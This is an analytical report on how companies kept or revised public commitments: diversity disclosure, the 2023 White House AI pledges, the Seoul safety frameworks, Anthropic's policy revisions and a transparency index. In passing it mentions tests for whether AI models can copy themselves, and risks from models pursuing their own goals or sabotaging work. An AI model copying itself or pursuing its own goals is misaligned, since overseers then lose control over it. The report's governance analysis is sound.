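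Companies with relatively few managers from racial minorities were less likely to publish. Within an industry, a company whose share of minority managers was 10 percentage points higher was just over 2 points more likely to have published its form, a difference equal to about a third of the average publication rate. Bourveau and colleagues also divided the minority share of each company's managers by the minority share of the staff from whom companies usually promote managers. This ratio averaged 0.82. Companies at the 75th percentile, where the gap between the two shares was small, were 1.2 points more likely to publish than companies at the 25th.

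They found no such link for women. In the average company, women made up almost the same share of managers as of lower-level staff, so companies had less bad news to withhold. Minority representation did not predict whether a company released other information about its workforce or published earnings forecasts. That makes it less likely that the companies with better figures were simply more open about everything.

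The result fits the idea that companies agree most easily to requests that require little change. Compiling the form takes every company about the same effort, but publishing it does more harm to a company's reputation if the figures look bad. The differences are modest, and Bourveau and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. More than a third of the large contractors they identified had objected to the release and are missing from the data, and their figures may have looked the worst.

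The study also covers a period when few companies published their workforce data, mostly before the comptroller's campaign. The released forms could still help answer the question about statements. A researcher could compare the 2020 figures of companies that agreed in September 2020 with those of the holdouts, at least for contractors that did not object to the release. If the two groups had similar figures, the harm from disclosing bad figures could not explain why some refused.

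The comptroller had asked companies only to publish the form, so a company that did so adopted the request in substance, without having to change how it hired or promoted people. In "Diversity Washing", which Bourveau and colleagues summarise, Baker and co-authors (2024) found that companies announced ambitious diversity targets and then fell short of them in their hiring. Investors can use a published form to detect this kind of symbolic adoption, and then have to decide whether to make a second, more demanding request.

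### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Political pressure on companies then reversed. The Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action in university admissions in 2023, and in January 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to target diversity programmes in private companies. McDonald's and Meta had already changed their policies in anticipation, and Target and BlackRock were among those that dropped their diversity goals after the order, according to HR Dive. Both Target and BlackRock had agreed in 2020 to publish the form, as the comptroller requested. Dropping their goals did not break that promise, but it shows how quickly a company can abandon a position on the same subject.

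Companies changed their language fastest. *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* (Duru, Lapitskaya and Titera, 2026) found that by 2025 no S&P 100 company still used the acronym DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) in the section on staff in its annual report. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing how many women sat on their boards also fell, from 91% to 60% in one year, according to figures from the Conference Board, a think tank, in Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025).

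Disclosure of the EEO-1 form held up better. The *Workplace Equity Report* from As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, counts 450 Russell 1000 companies as disclosing the form in 2025 and 358 in 2026. Losing a fifth in one year is a large drop, but 358 is still about three times the number that an 11% share implies for September 2021, although the two counts come from different organisations. As You Sow includes any company that released a form in the previous five years, so one that stopped publishing in 2024 would still be in the 2026 total, which hides part of the retreat. But a company that published only once, in 2020, would drop out around now whatever the political climate.

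Fortune 500 companies that had made strong commitments in 2020 were more likely than the rest to publicly defend their diversity programmes after Donald Trump returned to office. Tomaskovic-Devey and colleagues checked the companies' statements in March 2025 and found that eleven had defended their programmes. Nine of the eleven had made strong commitments in 2020, and none had been silent then. That is about 9% of the roughly 100 companies with strong commitments, compared with 0.5% of the other 400.

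Thirty-one companies had signalled that they would cut back or end their programmes, including at least six that had made strong pledges in 2020: Amazon, Meta, Google, Target, Ford and Walmart. At least 6% of the companies with strong pledges had retreated by then, compared with at most about 6% of the others. A strong statement in 2020 made a company more likely to defend its programme in public five years later, but there is no sign that it made the company less likely to abandon it. The other 92% of the Fortune 500 had said very little either way, and some of them may have changed their programmes without announcing it.

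This pattern is hard to explain if companies keep to their positions mainly because they fear looking inconsistent. All six companies could expect critics to quote their pledges, and they reversed course anyway. In terms of the decision rule, the government had made the policy harder to keep and the position easier to withdraw, since a company could now present its reversal as compliance. The rule would predict such reversals, but it would also predict them if the 2020 pledges had never influenced what the companies did.

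In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which collects the EEO-1 form, voted to begin ending the requirement that employers file it, Olson and Savage (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal civil rights agency moves to stop requiring demographic data collection*. Employers have had to file the data since 1966, and the vote opened a 30-day public comment period before any final decision, according to Governance Intelligence's *EEOC votes to scrap EEO-1 reporting to reshape workforce disclosure* (2026).

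If the agency goes ahead, a company that promised to publish its annual EEO-1 report will have no new federal report to publish, so its promise will lapse without the company breaking it or explaining itself to anyone. The request would also be harder to repeat, because those making it could no longer tell companies that they already have the figures. Some companies will still have to compile the data for state governments. A 2026 Colorado law requires certain employers with at least 100 staff to submit it from July 2027, in the federal form's format as of 1 March 2026, even if the federal requirement ends (Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*).

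## The safety commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023

Three years after the comptroller's letters, the US government made a much broader request of AI developers, which was also harder to check. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

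The first seven companies accepted the same text on the same day. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Companies that hoped to forestall or shape a law would probably have signed regardless of their earlier positions. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* presented the commitments as a contribution to the debate about new laws. The announcements also name only companies that agreed, so they can't show whether a prior position made a company more willing to sign.

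### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. Two concern safety. Companies promised to red-team new models, which means having staff and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. Two more concern security. Companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

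The other four concern public trust. Companies promised to develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on what their models can and can't do. They also promised to research societal risks such as bias, and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments vary in how specific they are. The red-teaming commitment lists the risks to examine, including whether a model can copy itself. Elsewhere, companies "commit generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children, with no standard for how much would be enough.

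In July, the commitments on particular models covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. A company whose next model was no more powerful than GPT-4 could argue that it had no duty to red-team that model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### What the first seven were already doing

The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would already be red-teaming their models before release, and that several already published some information about them. If so, parts of the request were shallow, meaning they required little change.

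*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the signatories, and the evidence it collects is the most useful guide to what each company had done and when. Some of the practices it describes predate the commitments. OpenAI announced a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, in April 2023. Anthropic had set out its safety research plans that March. Meta had announced a climate research partnership and a free AI course in 2022. The evidence for Amazon and Inflection includes nothing that clearly predates the commitments.

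Companies adopted other practices after making the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety information, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models for testing. Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI in 2023, announcing this in "Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI". The title links the change to the commitments, but Google might have made the change without them.

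### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 items, using the White House's wording. A company earned a point for each item that its public documents showed it had fulfilled. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every item and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The researchers accepted only information the companies had published themselves, not leaks, news reports or outside analysis. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024 and judged each company mainly on its flagship model at that time, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores therefore don't describe what the companies do now.

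The average score was 53%, and no company got full marks.

| Signed | Overall scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The study's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each. The table uses the higher figures from the study's item-by-item results, which match the study's published averages.

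The first group averaged 69% and the second 45%. The first group had longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues think the gap more likely arose because the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect of the kind von Stein found among states that signed the IMF's Article VIII.

The six companies with the highest scores are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership earned points on two of the 30 items, but that explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap. The members are also the first seven signatories without Inflection, so the effect of joining the forum is hard to separate from that of signing early. Inflection signed early, did not join the forum and scored 37%, but one company is very little evidence.

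The next table gives the results by commitment. The figures for the two groups follow from the study's item-by-item scores.

| Commitment | Items | First seven | Other nine | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated media | 4 | 100% | 86% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 76% | 56% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 71% | 42% | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 75% | 36% | 53% |
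| Red-teaming | 3 | 57% | 19% | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 43% | 30% | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 71% | 6% | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 38% | 11% | 23% |

Companies scored highest on identifying AI-generated media, partly because eight of them have flagship models that don't produce sound or images and so got full marks. The other eight still averaged 84%, more than on any other commitment.

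The lowest average score, for protecting model weights, has a similar problem. Palantir received all three points because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. The study's results section counts those points and gives an average of 23%, while its abstract counts Palantir as zero and gives 17%. The other eight later signatories all scored zero.

### Google's score for protecting model weights

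Google got one point out of three, or 33%. Wang and colleagues gave it no point for storing and working with its model weights in a secure environment, because they found no information about how Google protected the weights of its Gemini models during training. It also got no point for having a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee stealing the weights, because they found no clear sign of one that covered Gemini.

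The remaining item is whether only staff who need the weights for their jobs can access them. Google earned this point with a document about restricting its production services to the people who need access.

That point is debatable. The study's criteria require access controls that apply specifically to model weights. Cohere said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure to authorised employees who needed it for their work, but the company got no point because infrastructure isn't the same as weights. Anthropic lost the same point for a similar reason. By that standard, Google might have scored zero.

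In January 2025, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories about their progress. Google replied that it developed, trained and stored its models within its own infrastructure, where it could apply its general security framework with support from central security teams. It added that it had helped launch an industry coalition on AI security. The reply came too late to affect the score, and probably wouldn't have raised it. Google didn't say who could access the model weights or whether it watched for insider threats, and the criteria exclude general good practice in cybersecurity.

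### Why some commitments score higher than others

Companies might score well on commitments that match a position they already held, that require little of them, or that they can easily show in public they have kept. A watermarking scheme can meet all three conditions. Microsoft helped found an industry coalition on labelling the origin of media before it signed the commitments, and a watermark is useful only if others can detect it.

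Ease of proof doesn't fully explain the study's results. A company meets each item under public reporting by publishing something, so compliance should be equally easy to prove for all of them. Yet all 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed uses they prohibited or advised against, while only five reported safety evaluations of severe risks and five published the results of adversarial testing. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, whereas listing successful attacks could embarrass the company or help an attacker.

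Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to bug bounties. Here too, secrecy is unlikely to explain most of the zeros, because a company has to tell outsiders about a bounty if it wants them to report flaws, though some companies may run private programmes by invitation, as Cohere did.

A company also didn't need an established practice to earn a point. All 16 got one for joining the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, which the government launched in 2024, after the first commitments were made. Joining required little of them. This suggests that companies will sometimes adopt a practice they don't already have if doing so is easy, although those that signed in 2023 had already promised to join a forum of this kind.

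The study doesn't contain enough information to tell, in general, whether companies followed a practice because it cost little or because they were already following it. It doesn't measure what each practice costs or score what each company did before it signed. Its automated search covered evidence from the start of 2023, more than six months before the first commitments, so a company could earn points without changing anything. Meta even got two points for its partnership and course from 2022.

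Researchers could use the same 30 items to score documents published before and after 21 July 2023. If they also scored AI developers that never signed, they could estimate how much practices would have changed without the commitments.

Scores also depend on how strict the criteria are. No company got a point for helping citizens understand AI, though doing so isn't obviously expensive or hard to demonstrate. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the criterion required a lasting programme that covered the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Wang and colleagues decided that the fund covered only capabilities.

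### Failing to comply and failing to show compliance

A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without publishing proof. If a company carries out a practice with probability c and, when it does, publishes proof with probability s, its expected score on that item is c × s. For bug bounties and public reports, s is close to 1, so the score is a reasonable estimate of compliance.

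Companies may publish proof of very few of the practices they adopt to secure model weights. Excluding Palantir, the companies earned 8 of 45 possible points in this area, or 18%. They would have received the same score whether they had adopted all the practices and published proof of 18% of them, or adopted only 18% and published proof of every one.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their defences, and may lack permission to reveal what they share with governments. But they made the commitments very publicly, partly to earn people's trust, and people can't base trust on conduct they can't observe. The researchers also note that each security item was met by at least one company, so others could probably say more without weakening their defences.

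This reply is convincing for some commitments and weaker for others. The White House text's red-teaming commitment includes disclosing testing and safety procedures in public reports, although according to the study, only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that kept its red-teaming procedures secret therefore broke part of its promise, at least for models within scope. The text contains no such duty for the security of weights, so a zero there is much weaker evidence of a broken promise.

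Companies' own accounts of their progress don't prove that they kept the commitments either. All seven of the first signatories and Salesforce had published material about how they were meeting the commitments, but the researchers rejected some of their claims. Meta said it had shared information by releasing documents about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic went further than most by publishing a page that matches its actions to each promise, including those it later made at the Seoul summit, which makes its claims easier to check.

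Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center was more general than Google's. The centre had asked for an answer to each numbered commitment, but Amazon sent a statement on its safety work as a whole. The statement described working with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The study had given Amazon no point for external red-teaming, saying it had found no relevant evidence. But its explanation of another score noted that Amazon had reported using external red-teaming, though Amazon had not given the results. That report was some evidence, even if it might not have met the criteria, which required a description of what the outside testers did.

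Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. In July 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported a claim by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for this commitment, citing the company's 2023 announcement as evidence that the bounty covered such problems. If Stein-Perlman was right and OpenAI didn't change the rules before the end of 2024, it should probably have received neither point, which would lower its overall score from 83% to 77%, behind Anthropic's 80%.

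The two assessments agree more closely on self-replication. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, and the study found no evidence that they did. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company didn't test for self-replication specifically, but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. For Meta, this part of the low red-teaming score therefore reflected a test the company didn't run, rather than one it ran but didn't disclose.

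## Safety frameworks promised at the Seoul summit, and their revision

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first White House commitments, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen AI developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised, as asked, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Three of the sixteen already had a framework when they signed and thirteen did not, so of the AI cases, this one comes closest to a test of how a company's prior position affects its response to a request.

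### What the companies promised

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The thresholds had to be definite enough for someone to assess whether a model had crossed them. Each company also had to describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

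Keeping that last promise could require a company to abandon a model that was very expensive to train. But other parts of the text give companies a lot of discretion. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments and others it trusts. It can keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and the text sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

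The companies also reaffirmed eight practices, each matching one of the eight White House commitments. Nine of the sixteen companies had already made those commitments in 2023, so this part of the request required nothing new from them.

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, first proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identifies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the signatories that had detailed policies before the Seoul summit. Anthropic credits METR with the design that its policy follows, so the policy it had before Seoul was partly a response to an outsider's proposal.

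The table lists the sixteen original signatories. Its last column shows how many of nine elements each framework contained, based on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which checked the frameworks in December 2025. The elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development.

| Signatory | Framework before Seoul | White House commitments in 2023 | Framework by December 2025 | Elements (of 9) |
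|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| G42 | No | No | Yes | 9 |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| Naver | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| IBM | No | Yes | Summary of existing practices | – |
| Samsung | No | No | On-device AI only | – |
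| Inflection | No | Yes | No | – |
| Mistral | No | No | No | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | No | No | – |
| Zhipu | No | No | No | – |

About a month after the deadline, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included all ten of these frameworks. None of the other six companies had added one by December. The deadline may have helped, since every company that published one did so by around that time.

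The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. METR counts four additional companies, and its lists imply that these are Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but METR lists the other two among the companies that had not.

### Did an earlier framework make a difference?

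All three companies with an earlier framework had a framework in place at the deadline, compared with seven of the other thirteen. This comparison is close to meaningless because the three could meet the deadline with documents they had published before anyone asked for them. Heeb and Kölbel excluded companies in this position from their climate experiment. The difference could also be due to chance. If the ten companies with frameworks at the deadline were drawn at random from the sixteen, all three early adopters would be among them about 21% of the time.

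A stricter comparison counts only frameworks that meet the most demanding part of the request, which was for thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. Six of the sixteen companies had frameworks with all three elements in December 2025. These were all three early adopters and three of the other 13 companies (G42, Meta and Microsoft). If the six were picked at random, they would include all three early adopters only 3.6% of the time. But METR had already found these elements in the early adopters' policies in August 2024, three months after Seoul, so existing practice could explain the whole gap.

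The thirteen companies that did not already have a framework are a fairer test of the claim about prior positions, because six of them had taken a more general position by making the White House commitments in 2023. Four of those six published a framework, compared with three of the other seven. If companies that published nothing score zero, the first group averaged 5.0 of METR's nine elements and the second 2.9. This supports the claim only weakly, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft account for most of the first group's score and have far more staff to write such a document than most of the others. In addition, G42 had not made the White House commitments and has all nine elements, while IBM and Inflection had made them and have none.

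Some signatories may also have had little to put in a safety framework. The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that had stopped building such models could argue that it had no severe risks to manage.

More than half of the companies without a framework later published one. This counts against the strong version of the claim, that companies agree only where they already have a position. However, some may have been planning a framework anyway, and nobody recorded which companies declined to sign at Seoul.

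### What the frameworks contain

METR's comparison records whether each framework contains an element, not how good that element is. G42 gets credit for a threshold at which a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". Anthropic's equivalent threshold is easier to test because it specified a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. xAI also gets credit for thresholds, although it said it "may utilize" them. Cohere's framework focuses on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, not catastrophes.

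The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that built a tracker of the Seoul promises, applied a stricter standard nine days after the deadline. It found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of their promises. METR later found that Meta's framework contained every element it counted. Both findings can be right, since a framework can contain every element and still fall short of the commitment.

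Some frameworks also had escape clauses. In *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, an online comment on two of the policies, the tracker's author asked whether a policy fulfills the commitment if the company can abandon it when competitors do worse. Anthropic's policy already had such a clause.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 protects against misuse and against theft of model weights by criminals and most other non-state attackers. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised that "we will pause training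 until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security.

Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced the company at the ASL-3 level, for which it introduced safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and describes the cost as reasonable. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built the classifiers without the policy.

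Anthropic also revised its policy in ways that may have been sensible but made compliance easier. In October 2024 it disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to cover theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic called this revision minor and argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers lay elsewhere.

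By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching another threshold. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February it judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

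Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0, which replaced that threshold with a higher one and no longer required the case. More importantly, it separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The stronger safeguards are among the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

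### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. It says that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic gives three further reasons. First, the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they are dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models are available. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety, although Anthropic had hoped they would be helping to enforce safeguards across the industry by this stage. Third, the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since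 the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

In place of the pledge, the company promised a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

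Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, argue that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that admits high risk but justifies the release. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

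People disagree about how much Anthropic had originally promised. The original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily have taken it for a binding promise. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest retreat to a pledge it would not keep.

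Anthropic's rewritten policy is also in tension with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had cited its earlier policy as helping to satisfy them, and they include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds. The commitments let a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did at length. But that clause covers changes in how a company meets the agreed outcomes, and it probably doesn't cover making one of the central promises depend on what competitors do.

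### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also revised their frameworks by December 2025, but METR still found conditions in each for halting both deployment and development. OpenAI had replaced its trial version with a second, which sets two levels of capability. OpenAI promised not to release a model that reached "High" until it had "sufficiently" minimised the risks, and to require safeguards even during development if a model reached "Critical". Google DeepMind was using version 3.0, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

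Anthropic argues that its policy encouraged both companies to adopt similar ones within months. They may have been responding to METR's proposal or to pressure from governments, but if they did follow Anthropic's example, they could also follow it in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return. METR made its comparison two months before the rewrite, so it can't show whether any company has done this.

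The revised frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's second version tracks only biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic had decided by 2025 that it did not understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. A campaigner who wants companies to test for manipulation can therefore cite Google DeepMind's own framework, but has no such position to cite at OpenAI or Anthropic. Revisions can also remove a position. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its references to cyber operations without explanation, according to Williams and Freund.

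### When a pledge still binds

A position gives outsiders leverage only while the company would lose more by withdrawing it than by keeping it. The earlier decision rule can show why a company might withdraw a pledge before anyone tries to enforce it. Suppose that once a dangerous model exists, a company loses 5 if it breaks a pledge to pause (B = 2 for refusing and H = 3 for hypocrisy), and even more if it withdraws the pledge at that point. If it withdraws the pledge in advance, it loses only 1, plus another 2 if it later refuses to pause. Let *q* be the chance that the situation ever arises.

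If a pause would cost 20, the company would break the pledge rather than pause, so keeping the pledge has an expected cost of 5*q*. Withdrawing it early costs 1 + 2*q*, which is less if *q* is above one-third. The company therefore withdraws the pledge once the danger is likely enough, but the pledge would not have produced a pause anyway. If a pause would cost only 4, keeping the pledge has an expected cost of 4*q*, and the company withdraws early only if *q* is above one-half. Otherwise it keeps the pledge and pauses if the danger arises.

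The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's record fits the pattern. It met the ASL-3 standard, which was manageable, and withdrew its commitments to the higher standards before reaching those levels, when it judged that they might be impossible to meet alone. But its managers' values could also explain this record.

Outsiders can make it harder for a company to withdraw a commitment by having someone else keep the record of it, as the SBTi does for climate targets. The Seoul commitments left each company in charge of its own safety framework, and Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July 2026. It published each change with its reasons, so anyone can compare the versions.

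Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still contains promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, but these promises now depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with a comparable model can make that case and Anthropic can't yet match them. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. To hold Anthropic to a delay, an outsider would have to show that the company is well ahead of its competitors, or first persuade all of them to adopt strong safeguards.

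## Requests that AI developers disclose more

The Seoul commitments let each developer decide how much to publish about its models. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and shareholders have pressed developers to disclose more. In three cases they made nearly the same request to several developers, which makes the companies' answers easier to compare.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other software is built. One of its stated aims is to encourage developers to share more, so it also serves as a request for disclosure. A company earns a point for each of 100 indicators on which it has disclosed enough. One indicator covers how much computing power the final training run used. Others concern the model itself, such as its risks,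 or what happens after release, such as who uses it.

For the first edition, the researchers collected public information on ten companies and let each company dispute its scores. From 2024 they asked companies to submit a report covering every indicator, which could include unpublished information. In the third edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies had four weeks to write their reports and could request up to two more. Two researchers scored each answer separately. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, and these exchanges raised the average score by 9.7 points.

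| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies asked for a report | – | 19 | 23 |
| Companies that submitted one | – | 14 | 7 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Asking companies to disclose more seems to have worked in 2024. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and this information accounted for about half of the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer received. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that scores rose by 6 to 7 points in each of the index's three parts. Some of the new information revealed little, such as several companies' statements that they used no human labour to create training data. But several companies also disclosed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used.

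The 17-point drop in the average in 2025 doesn't measure a change in secrecy alone, because the indicators and the companies scored also changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, making some stricter and some more lenient. For example, a company no longer earned a point for saying that its model could generate text, but it could now earn one by explaining that a contract prevented a disclosure. The researchers also scored four companies that were not in the 2024 edition, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

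Fewer companies cooperated, too. Seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted submitted reports in 2025, and all seven had also done so in 2024. At least 11 of the 23 had submitted a report in 2024, so around 60% of the earlier participants agreed again. If the seven were a random draw from the 23, the chance that all of them had taken part before would be below 1%. This is some evidence that a company that has agreed once is more likely to agree again. However, taking part in an index is not the same as taking a public position, and a company with staff who handle such requests might agree twice without feeling bound by its first answer.

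Of the companies that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. However, the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

### Which subjects opened up

The 2025 results vary more by subject than by any simple measure of openness. The table shows the 13 companies' average share of points on the most closed and most open subjects.

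| Subject | Average |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 15% |
| Amount and type of use | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the company obtained its data, including human labour | 31% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release of the model | 69% |
| Protections for those who build on or use the model | 75% |

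Companies disclosed little about their training data in 2023, and that has not changed. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for disclosing the data's size and make-up, and only IBM named the sources it had licensed. Companies disclosed somewhat more about computing power in 2024, but in 2025 only IBM and Writer said how much their final training run had used. Ten companies disclosed none of the main information about the environmental effects of building their models.

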